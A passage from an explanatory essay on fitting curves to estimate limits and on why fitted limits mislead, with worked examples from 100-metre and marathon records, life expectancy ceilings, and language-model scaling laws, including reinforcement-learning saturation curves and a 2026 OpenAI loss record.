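The first four curves have three parameters each and fit about equally well, but the power law's limit is 26 units below the exponential's and far outside the exponential's 95% profile interval of 73.0 to 76.9. That interval is calculated assuming the trend is exponential. The logarithm fits noticeably worse, although its r² is still 0.99.

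The power law's limit also depends on where the forecaster starts counting. Replacing t + 1 with t + 3 raises the limit to about 70 and lowers the residual sum to 0.36. As the start moves further back, the power law approaches the exponential. These six points are therefore compatible with limits from about 49 to 75, and the estimate depends on which formula the forecaster chooses.

The logistic has the smallest errors, even though the data came from an exponential with a limit of 75. Meade and Islam, whom Sandberg and colleagues quote, found the same problem in their 1998 work on technological forecasting. They simulated series from known curves and found that measures of fit alone were not enough to tell which curve had produced the data. They called the usual policy of identifying the right model and then forecasting with it "difficult, if not impossible".

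One response is to average the curves. A common method weights each curve by how well it fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. For the four curves with limits, the weights are 43% for the logistic, 29% for the Gompertz, 17% for the exponential and 10% for the power law. The weighted averages are about 72 for the limit and 74.5 for the forecast at step 10.

The average forecast is a reasonable compromise, but the average limit is less useful. None of the four curves has a limit of 72. Three of them make nearly the same assumption, so the average counts it three times. If the forecaster adds the logarithm, which has no limit, there is no average limit, however small the logarithm's weight. It is more informative to average the forecasts for particular dates and list each curve's limit separately.

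### Curves that agree and then diverge

More data from the same stretch of the curve may not help. Sandberg and colleagues showed this by writing S-curves as

dy/dt = k·H(y)·y

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches its limit. For the logistic, H = 1 − y/b, so damping begins immediately and a perfect set of early measurements would reveal the limit. But suppose that damping begins only when y reaches half its limit. Until then the series is a pure exponential, whatever the limit is. A series that has reached 10 could have a limit of 20 or 2,000, and even infinitely many error-free measurements could not distinguish them.

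This can happen when the people who respond first differ from those who respond later. The early buyers of a new product, for example, may be enthusiasts whose behaviour can't be used to predict the majority's. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated epidemics in a population split into two groups, with 10% of the people in one and 90% in the other. Two combinations of immunity and incubation period produced the same case curve for 18 days and then very different ones.

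Most series in sport have already started to slow, so the forecaster has some evidence about damping, but only about the damping so far. Sandberg and colleagues drew curves that coincide up to their midpoint. Beyond it, some approach the same limit at very different speeds and others approach different limits. In the six-point series, the exponential and the power law differ by less than 0.6 units at every observed step and separate afterwards in the same way.

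Forecasters who fit S-curves too early tend to place the midpoint close to the present, which puts the limit near twice the current value. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless there is reason to think damping sets in early. They cite a 2020 forecast of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, the actual number was at least ten times as high.

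Their main remedy is to know more about the process. In one experiment of 500 trials, they used five noisy points from before the midpoint of a logistic curve to estimate its limit, which was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also estimated the growth rate and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate. These averages overstate the benefit of knowing the rate. The standard deviation was 0.14 with the estimated rate and 0.19 with the true rate. If those figures describe the variation between trials, the typical error was about 0.18 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. The prior for the limit also helped, because it was uniform between 0 and 2 and therefore centred on the true value.

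### Limits for the 100 metres

The men's 100 metres shows how far published limits can differ for one event. In *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008), the biologist Mark Denny applied three statistical models to racing results. For humans, he used the world's best times of each year over about a century, according to Stanford Magazine's *Speed Limits Ahead*. In *Modelling the development of world records in running* (2006), Kuper and Sterken fitted Gompertz curves to 16 events, and The Conversation gives their limit for the men's 100 metres. Radicchi's two limits come from the exponential model of Olympic medallists.

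| Forecast | Limit | Compared with Bolt's 9.58 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris group, 2008 | 9.67 s | 0.09 s slower |
| Kuper and Sterken | 9.55 s | 0.03 s faster |
| Denny | 9.48 s | 0.10 s faster |
| Radicchi, all medallists | 8.80 s | 0.78 s faster |
| Radicchi, gold medallists | 8.28 s | 1.30 s faster |

Bolt's 2009 record rules out only the first of these limits and is equally consistent with 9.55 and 8.28. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* gives an extreme-value estimate of 9.56, which supports the slower end of the range.

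Accurate short-term forecasts don't show which curve has the right limit either. Radicchi forecast a winning time of 9.63 seconds, give or take 0.13, for the 2012 London Olympics, and Bolt won in 9.63. The same model gave an even chance of a time under 9.50 by 2020, which no one has yet run. It could be right about one Games and badly wrong about the limit because the average improvement per Games was only 4% of the gap between the current time and the limit. From a time of 9.69, that is an improvement of 0.06 seconds if the limit is 8.28 and 0.01 seconds if it is 9.48. These differ by much less than winning times vary from one Games to the next.

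Comparing limits across events can expose errors that aren't visible in any single fit. Radicchi's best estimate for the marathon was 1:36:11, an average of less than 23 minutes per 10 kilometres. The estimated limit for the 10,000 metres was 25:39, so runners would eventually be faster over the longer distance. Radicchi acknowledged the inconsistency and advised taking the limits "with a grain of salt". Kuper and Sterken checked their limits against one another using the known relationship between distance and record time.

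In *Lower bounds for athletic performance*, Blest fitted several nonlinear models to a measure of the general standard of running records and reported a range of limits for each event. Reporting a range is more honest than giving one limit from the best-fitting model, though the range covers only the curves that Blest tried.

Nevill and Whyte fitted their logistic curves to middle and long distances, so they gave no limit for the 100 metres. The logistic fitted significantly better than a straight line and put men's records within 1–3% of their limits. They thought the women's 1,500 metres record of 3:50.46 might already have reached its limit, but Genzebe Dibaba ran 3:50.07 in 2015 and Faith Kipyegon lowered the record to 3:48.68 in 2025. The better fit was good evidence that improvement was slowing, but it did not show that the logistic had the right limit.

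### Denny's marathon limits

Denny's marathon forecasts have had a harder test than the 100 metres forecast. *100 m World record could go as low as 9.48 s*, a news item in the journal that published the study, first gave the women's marathon limit as 2:12:41. A correction changed it to "2 h 15.25 min", or 2:15:15, only ten seconds faster than Paula Radcliffe's record at the time. Denny suspected that female marathon runners would be the first to test the predictions.

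Women have since beaten both versions of the limit, even if Ruth Chepngetich's disputed 2:09:56 is excluded. World Athletics lists Tigst Assefa's times in Berlin as 2:11:53 in 2023 and 2:11:04 in 2026. Her 2026 time is more than four minutes faster than the corrected limit and 97 seconds faster than the original one.

Men have also narrowly beaten their predicted limit. Denny thought they could take between 2 minutes 7 seconds and 4 minutes 23 seconds off Haile Gebrselassie's record. If Denny used the 2:03:59 that Gebrselassie ran in September 2008, the fastest predicted time is 1:59:36, and Sabastian Sawe's record of 1:59:30 is 6 seconds faster. If Denny used Gebrselassie's previous record, the predicted times would be slower and Sawe would have beaten them by more.

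Denny's results for animals are more secure. The winning speed in the Kentucky Derby has not improved since the 1940s, and greyhound speeds levelled off in the 1970s, even though breeders were producing more horses and dogs. When a series has been flat for decades, every curve with a limit puts that limit close to the current value, so the choice of curve hardly matters. The choice matters most for series that are still improving, such as the men's marathon.

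### The Paris group's Gompertz curve

In 2008, Berthelot and colleagues fitted exponential curves to world records and expected half of the records to stop improving, within the 0.05% tolerance, in 2027. In 2010, they kept that tolerance but fitted Gompertz curves to the results of each year's ten best performers. By that test, 64% of athletics events had already stopped improving, in about 1993 on average.

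The choice of curve can't explain all of the 34-year difference, because top-ten performances can stall while records continue to improve. The difference still shows how much a predicted date can depend on choices the forecaster makes before fitting a curve. The average adjusted r² was 0.68 in the newer analysis, compared with 0.91 in 2008. The lower value doesn't make the newer analysis worse, because yearly performances scatter more than records and the 2008 procedure selected periods that gave a good fit.

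The swimming results are a better test of the method. According to the Gompertz curves, 16 of the 34 swimming events had stopped improving, in 1990 on average. All 16 began to improve again around 2000, which the team attributed largely to new swimsuits. An event can therefore improve again even after its curve has flattened to within 0.05% of its limit.

### The straight-line mistake

Forecasters can also go wrong by leaving the limit out. In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (2004), Tatem, Guerra and colleagues fitted straight lines to a century of winning times in the Olympic 100 metres. The women's line was steeper and crossed the men's just before the 2156 Games, for which the forecast was 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The 95% interval for the crossing ran from 2064 to 2788.

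The team had tried more complicated curves and found no evidence that extra parameters significantly improved the fit. That was a fair reason to use a line for the next few Games, and the forecasts for 2008 were good. They were 9.73 ± 0.144 seconds for men and 10.57 ± 0.232 for women, and the winning times were 9.69 and 10.78, according to The Conversation. But with one winner every four years, the data could not have revealed a slight slowdown. The ten best times of every year would have provided forty times as many observations.

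*The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study from the Calling Bullshit website on misleading uses of data, quotes a reply by Kenneth Rice, who pointed out that the same lines predict times below zero in about 2636. The case study also extends the model backwards, which gives a sprinter at the first ancient Olympics in 776 BC a time of 40 seconds. Including the three Games after 2004 delayed the predicted crossing by more than eighty years, mainly because the women's line became flatter.

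Tatem and colleagues, who fitted straight lines, and the forecasters who fitted limits made the same mistake of treating a good fit as evidence for the curve they chose. A straight line and an exponential can both pass a test of fit when the data contain too little curvature to tell them apart. Tatem and colleagues' interval of more than 700 years was still too narrow, because it allowed for uncertain slopes but not for the possibility that the lines would bend.

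### Testing forecasts from past dates

A rolling-origin test measures how well a curve forecasts instead of how well it fits. The forecaster cuts the series off at a past date, fits the curve to the earlier data, forecasts the values that followed and records the errors. Repeating this from successive dates gives an average error for each method. At each date, the forecaster must make all the choices, including the period and the type of curve, using only the data available then.

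The table applies the test to four simple rules on the six-point series. Each rule forecasts a step using only the values before it.

| Rule | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 84.2 | 80.7 | 77.9 | 2.4 |
| Repeat the last change | 78.8 | 77.2 | 75.1 | 1.5 |
| Exponential through the last three values | 81.5 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 0.9 |
| Repeat 80% of the last change | 79.9 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 0.8 |
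| Actual value | 80.7 | 77.9 | 77.1 | |

The last rule forecasts slightly better than the others, even though the exponential is the true curve, because the rule has no rate constant to estimate from noisy data. But three forecasts are far too few to choose between the rules, and in a longer test the errors from neighbouring dates would overlap and so would not be independent.

Heazlewood (2006), in *Prediction Versus Reality*, ran a test of this kind from a single starting date per sport. Heazlewood and colleagues had earlier fitted eleven types of curve to the average performance of Olympic finalists and kept the best one for each event, judged mainly by r². Heazlewood compared the forecasts from those curves with results from the 2000 and 2004 Games and found that most were too optimistic. In the longer swimming races, the predicted times were 4.5–7% faster than the actual times. Performances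 in some events had got worse, which none of the models had allowed for.

The events with the best fits did not have the best forecasts. The high jump had the highest r² in athletics, 0.94, but jumpers fell short of the predicted heights. The men's 100 metres had the lowest, 0.66, and the finalists were only very slightly faster than predicted. That accuracy is weak evidence about the long run, since the same curve reaches zero seconds in the year 5038.

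A rolling-origin test can score forecasts over the period that matters to the user, such as ten or twenty years, but it can't score the limit itself because nobody has observed it. The test also produces a fitted limit at each past date. If those limits moved by several units as data arrived, the latest one will probably move too.

### Damped trends

The rule of repeating 80% of the last change is a simple case of damped-trend smoothing, which Gardner and McKenzie introduced in 1985. The full method keeps running estimates of the current level and of the trend, meaning the change per period. It updates both after each observation, with weights that determine how strongly they respond to new data. A damping factor φ between 0 and 1 then shrinks the trend at every future step, so the forecast for h steps ahead is

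level + trend·(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

As h grows, the sum in brackets approaches φ/(1 − φ), and the forecast approaches

level + trend·φ/(1 − φ)

The forecast is an exponential approach to a limit, with a rate constant of −ln φ. This limit is calculated from the latest level and trend and moves whenever they do, rather than being fixed for the whole series. With φ = 0.8, it is the level plus four times the trend. If the level is the latest value and the trend is the latest change, the limits after steps 2 to 5 of the six-point series are 62.6, 66.7, 66.7 and 73.9.

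Damping has a good record in forecasting competitions, in which organisers withhold the end of many real series and compare how well different methods predict it. In the M3 competition, published in 2000 with 3,003 series, the damped trend was more accurate on average than the same kind of smoothing without damping. The M4 competition of 2018 had the same result with 100,000 series. A plain average of three smoothing methods, including the damped trend, did better there than any of the three alone, which is evidence for averaging forecasts.

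These results support damping as a precaution against extending a trend too far, but they don't validate the implied limit, because both competitions tested yearly series only six years ahead. The limit also depends heavily on φ. At the end of the six-point series, raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the limit from 73.9 to 69.9, and a φ of 0.98 lowers it to 37.9. Forecasts for the next step differ by less than 0.2 across that range, so short-term accuracy is little help in choosing φ.

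Record series are also a problem for the damped trend, because each year without a new record adds a change of zero and shrinks the estimated trend. After 26 years without a new mile record, the method would have put the limit almost exactly at the old time, which Josh Kerr then beat. The method works better on each year's best performance.

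## When the conditions behind a limit change

A fitted limit applies only to the conditions behind the data, as new swimsuits and running shoes showed. Life expectancy and machine learning are harder tests of fitted limits because their main source of improvement has changed several times. Machine learning researchers can also hold the method fixed and check whether a fitted limit then works.

### Ceilings for life expectancy

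Life expectancy is the average age at which newborns would die if current death rates never changed. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, compared the ceilings experts had proposed with the highest national life expectancy in each year. For women, the highest figure rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 years in Japan by 2002. The rise averaged 0.243 years per calendar year, and a straight line fitted it with an r² of 0.992.

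In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach without radical innovations, and obtained a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. American life expectancy was then about 57, but non-Maori women in New Zealand, for which Dublin had no data, had already reached 65.93 years in 1921. Dublin's limit is the first on Oeppen and Vaupel's list. They found that life expectancy had exceeded every limit published from 1928 to 1990, on average five years after publication. Some later limits had not been exceeded by 2002.

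The ceilings came from several methods. The table combines cases from Oeppen and Vaupel with others that the demographer John Wilmoth describes in *In Search of Limits*.

| Ceiling | Value | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dublin, 1928 | 64.75 years | judgement of the lowest possible death rate at each age |
| Whelpton and colleagues, 1947 | 72.1 years for US-born white men in 2000 | judgement of the largest reasonable fall in death rates |
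| Ryder, 1975 | 85.6 years for women, 82.5 for men | extrapolation to the point where everyone dies at the same age |
| Fries, 1980 | about 85 years | extrapolation of life expectancy from different ages until the lines meet |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | 35 more years at age 50 | assumed reductions in causes of death |

Dublin, Whelpton and Olshansky based their limits on assumptions about how far death rates could fall. Fries and Ryder extrapolated straight lines and took the limit from the point where the lines had to stop. None of these limits is the asymptote of a curve fitted to life expectancy itself. In Fries's version, expected age at death rises faster when calculated from birth than from older ages, so the lines meet, around 2045 for the United States. Wilmoth objected that nothing explains why the lines should rise steadily until they meet and then stay flat. According to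 *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, the lines meet later and at a higher age when the base period is more recent.

The broken ceilings therefore count more against experts' judgement of what medicine could achieve than against curve fitting. An exponential-decay curve fitted to the women's record would have been almost straight, with a limit too distant or too uncertain to use.

Fitted curves would also have failed on death rates in the United States. Wilmoth describes how these fell quickly in the 1940s, partly because of antibiotics and sulfa drugs. By the mid-1950s those drugs could reduce death rates little further, and from about 1954 to 1968 the decline slowed considerably for women and almost stopped for men. A forecaster with data up to 1968 would have seen a clear approach to a limit. Death rates then began to fall quickly again, as changes in smoking, diet and exercise and better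 treatment of high blood pressure reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke. The earlier data could be used to estimate roughly how much antibiotics would lower death rates, but not the effect of treatments for heart disease.

Official forecasters often assumed that life expectancy would reach a limit. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006) cites a review of 13 European Union countries in the early and mid-1990s. Forecasters in all 13 assumed that improvement would slow, and those in ten assumed that life expectancy would reach a final value by a set date.

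### When falling death rates produce a straight line

If death rates fall by a steady percentage each year, life expectancy can rise in a straight line. An adult's risk of dying rises by roughly 10% with each year of age, so if death rates at every age fall by 1%, an adult faces the risk that someone about a tenth of a year younger faced before. Repeating this every year adds about one year of life expectancy per decade. Oeppen and Vaupel give the same rule in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency volume: a decline of N percent a year adds about N years per decade.

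A death rate that falls by a constant percentage follows an exponential approach with a floor of zero. Life expectancy then has no limit, even though the death rate has one. (The rule is approximate, partly because risk rises more slowly with age after about 80.)

Life expectancy has a limit if death rates can't fall below some level above zero. Wilmoth calls this the limit-distribution hypothesis, and it doesn't require a maximum possible age. If a fraction f of today's death rate at each age can't be removed, life expectancy can still rise by a total of about 10·ln(1/f) years. The next table assumes that death rates initially fall by 2.5% a year in every case and that the removable part shrinks exponentially.

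| Irreducible share of today's death rate | Gain after 20 years | Gain after 50 years | Eventual gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 5.0 years | 12.5 years | no limit |
| 10% | 4.8 years | 11.3 years | 23 years |
| 25% | 4.5 years | 9.4 years | 14 years |

After twenty years, the three cases differ by half a year at most, although their limits range from 14 extra years to infinity. One bad influenza season could hide part of that difference.

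Demographers have also looked for a limit by comparing countries. If improvement is proportional to the gap, and all countries share the same limit, those with the highest death rates should improve fastest. Wilmoth reports a study of people aged 80 to 99 in 27 developed countries. The correlation between a country's death rate in the 1970s and its later pace of improvement was −0.10 for men and −0.35 for women, whereas a shared limit would produce a positive correlation. Without Eastern Europe, the correlations were 0.30 for men and 0.07 for women. Wilmoth concluded that the data could rule out a nearby limit but not a distant one.

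### The case for a slowdown

The straight line has also predicted poorly since 2002. Japan's official life tables put women's life expectancy at 84.93 years in 2001 and 87.45 in 2019. At the line's pace of 0.243 years annually, it would have reached 89.3 by 2019, so Japanese women gained only a little more than half of the predicted increase. The critics in the Swedish volume, Ronald Lee and Juha Alho, had warned that leading countries tend to fall below the record line over time. The record can keep rising only if another country takes the lead.

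In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined eight of the longest-lived national populations, including Japan, Sweden and Spain, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They found that improvements in life expectancy slowed between 1990 and 2019. According to the German magazine sportärztezeitung, they expect at most 15% of women and 5% of men to survive to 100. Oeppen and Vaupel had written that half the girls born in countries such as France and Japan might live that long.

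The 15% limit is conditional because the study makes an exception for treatments that markedly slow ageing. Olshansky calls it "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", as quoted by Flood in *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*. It is more careful than the 1990 ceiling, which Japanese women passed in 1996, though that ceiling also made an exception for breakthroughs in controlling ageing. Unlike the observed slowdown after 1990, the 15% limit depends on a judgement about how much further death rates can fall.

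In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) estimated cohort life expectancy, the average age that people born in a given year actually reach, for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 high-income countries. They used six methods to forecast the death rates these people will face in the rest of their lives.

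In the leading country, cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year between 1900 and 1938. In the six forecasts for later cohorts, it rises by 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37% to 52% slower. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but no cohort in the forecasts reaches that average.

Mortality forecasts have often been too pessimistic, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose life expectancy they already knew. CP-splines, a newer method, was off by 0.36 years on average. Its forecasts for the 1939–1958 cohorts are 2.75 years below the old straight line, so an error of the same size would account for 13% of that shortfall. The standard Lee–Carter method's forecasts were 2.37 years too low in the test, and the same error would account for 79% of its shortfall. The CP-splines forecasts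 are therefore better evidence, and they also show the smallest slowdown in the leading country, 37%.

The strongest evidence comes from the ages at which the gains occurred. These are the average gains in years of life per birth year in Switzerland, often the leading country.

| Age group | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 | Same, if future death rates fall twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
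| 0–5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, and 70% from people under 20. Everyone in the study had already reached 20, so those losses are observed and don't depend on a forecast. The limit on progress against child deaths can also be calculated without fitting a curve. In a country where 4 in 1,000 children die before age five, preventing all of those deaths would add about a third of a year to life expectancy.

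Gains after 60, by contrast, hardly slow in these forecasts. One source of improvement has nearly run out while another continues, which is reason to expect slower progress but doesn't give a final value. Andrade and colleagues don't offer one, and they make no claim about people born after 2000. Breakthroughs in old age could restore the old pace, but even doubling the rate of mortality decline would make up only about a third of the shortfall.

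*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compares life expectancy in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. The table gives the average yearly gain in life expectancy, in days, for the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy and the tenth with the lowest.

| | 1992–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2019 |
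| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, highest tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Men, lowest tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 |
| Women, highest tenth | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Women, lowest tenth | 94 | 75 | 39 |

In the 1990s the lowest regions improved fastest, as expected if every region were approaching the same limit. By the 2010s the highest regions were improving faster. A common limit can't explain this, because it would slow the leading regions first. Bonnet and colleagues link the slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which increased across large areas of Germany and France. They describe gains in the leading regions as remarkably stable, although for women those gains fell by a third between the 2000s and the 2010s. Much of the European slowdown therefore seems to come from regions that failed to reach levels other regions had already reached.

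### Scaling laws as exponential approaches

Machine-learning researchers fit limits to a quantity they can measure much more precisely. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its usual score is called the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over many tokens.

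Loss falls as developers spend more computation on training. A common formula for this is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation and E is the limit. Writing x for ln C turns C^(−α) into exp(−αx), so the formula becomes

L = E + A·exp(−αx)

Loss follows the same exponential approach to a limit, with the logarithm of computation in place of time and α as the rate constant. The gap between loss and its limit halves whenever computation grows by a factor of 2^(1/α). If developers multiply computation by the same factor every year and change nothing else, loss also approaches its limit exponentially in time.

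Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the best-known early estimate of E. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a version with separate terms for the number of adjustable parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated E, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training data, at 1.69. Its fitted exponents were 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. With the best division of computation C between the two, the gap between the loss and E shrinks roughly as C^(−0.15), so halving the gap takes about 90 times as much computation.

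Two years later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered most of the data from a published chart and refitted the formula. The new estimate of E was 1.82, with a standard error of about 0.03, and the estimated increase in computation needed to halve the gap fell to about 50 times. The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably used fewer than 500. That team traced the error to an optimiser that had stopped too early.

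The two fits give similar predictions for a model that developers could build. For Chinchilla, the team's own 70-billion-parameter model, they predict losses of about 1.94 and 1.97. But the predicted loss is about 0.25 above the estimated limit in the first fit and 0.16 above it in the second. The fits disagree mostly in the part of the curve that no experiment had reached.

### Randomness in the data and limits of a recipe

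E has an appealing interpretation as the randomness of language itself. If text comes from a probability distribution p and a model assigns probabilities q, the expected loss is

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, the average unpredictability of the data. KL(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. No model's average loss can therefore be lower than the entropy.

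A fitted limit E equals the entropy only if the training recipe, given unlimited model size and data, would bring the model's probabilities arbitrarily close to the true ones. Otherwise E also includes an error that this recipe can't remove, and a better recipe can reach a loss below E.

A limit can come from the data or from the method of prediction, as two strings of digits show. In the first, a machine draws each digit at random, so the best possible loss is ln 10, or 2.30. The second contains the digits of pi from some distant position. A model that uses only statistical patterns will level off at 2.30 on both, and its learning curves will look the same. But the digits of pi aren't random, so a program given the position can calculate them and reach a loss of zero. More measurements of the statistical model's loss would not reveal that its limit on pi came from the method.

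E also depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens. The estimates of E for Chinchilla's data, 1.69 and 1.82, can't be used as a lower limit for computer code, which is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

### Saturating curves in reinforcement learning

A lower limit on a model's loss does not set an upper limit on its capability, because predicting text is only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss after the first stage but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

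Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether this second stage has predictable limits of its own. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one AI chip. During each run they measured the share of held-out problems that the model solved, and fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

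R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the limit, M the amount of computation at which half the improvement has happened, and B the steepness. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of computation, ln C, so near the end it approaches A exponentially in ln C, with rate constant B.

The extrapolations worked well. In a series of comparisons, the team fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted the pass rate up to 16,000. They also fitted it to the first half of their largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and the later measurements stayed close to the predicted curve. Repeated runs suggested that the limit was uncertain by about two percentage points.

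This is a real forecasting test, but doubling the computation leaves part of the curve untested. If B is 1 and the fit ends at four times the midpoint, the model has made 80% of its possible improvement by the end of the fit. Doubling the computation brings it to 89%, so the last 11% is still an extrapolation.

In the experiments, some changes, such as how the training signal averages over answers, mainly affected how quickly the model learned, while others changed where it levelled off. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted limit from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems slowed progress at first but raised the limit, so the method that looked best early could end up behind.

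The scale goes to 100%, and the same base model levelled off at different heights under different recipes, so neither 52% nor 61% measures how many of the problems are solvable. Within a recipe, the fitted limit was useful because the team kept everything else constant. Conditions are rarely that constant in athletics or medicine.

### The break in the 2026 loss record

OpenAI's models provide a test in which the recipe did change. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to establish a common measure of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in this record for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI measured all the losses on one fixed set of code from its codebase and kept that set out of training.

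Cotra and Denain fitted two straight segments that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. An exponential-decay curve can't produce this speedup, because its improvement always slows.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-4's release in March 2023, the earlier rate of 0.022 a year would have reached 0.76 around the beginning of 2030. A levelling curve would have done worse. If it had started from 0.91 at that rate, its limit would have been above 0.76 unless its half-life was longer than 4.7 years.

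The break does not prove that the scaling law failed, however, since the law relates loss to computation and the record relates it to dates. Raschka says he would still like to see the same chart plotted against training computation. Along an unchanged curve,

rate of fall in loss = α × gap × growth rate of ln C

The gap can't have been larger in 2026 than before, so a fall 7.1 times as fast requires ln C to grow at least 7.1 times as fast. If computation had previously quadrupled every year, it would now have to grow about 19,000-fold a year, which is implausible. If it had previously grown 50% a year, it would now have to grow about 18-fold a year, which a company could manage for a short time after saving up computing power.

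gw (2026) proposes an explanation of this second kind in *gw's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity that had been waiting. On this account, the slow period came from a temporary obstacle, and the fast one is partly catching up. The explanation fits the timing but relies on public remarks and outside estimates. Publishing the amount of computation behind each model would help settle the question.

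The faster trend is also a poor basis for a long forecast, because it covers less than a year and only a few models. The test code stayed the same throughout, so easier test material can't have caused the fall, but training data that have come to resemble OpenAI's code more closely could have.

Whether OpenAI improved its recipe or removed an obstacle to using more computation, the earlier slowdown had not come from randomness in the code, so a limit fitted to the 2022–2025 losses is not a reliable estimate of that randomness. A loss of 0.76 puts an upper bound on it, because no model's average loss can be lower than the code's entropy. The record gives no lower bound above zero.

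According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling to that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the recent rate and around three years at the earlier one. Nobody yet knows whether the entropy of the code is above 0.70, and if it is, no model will ever reach that range.
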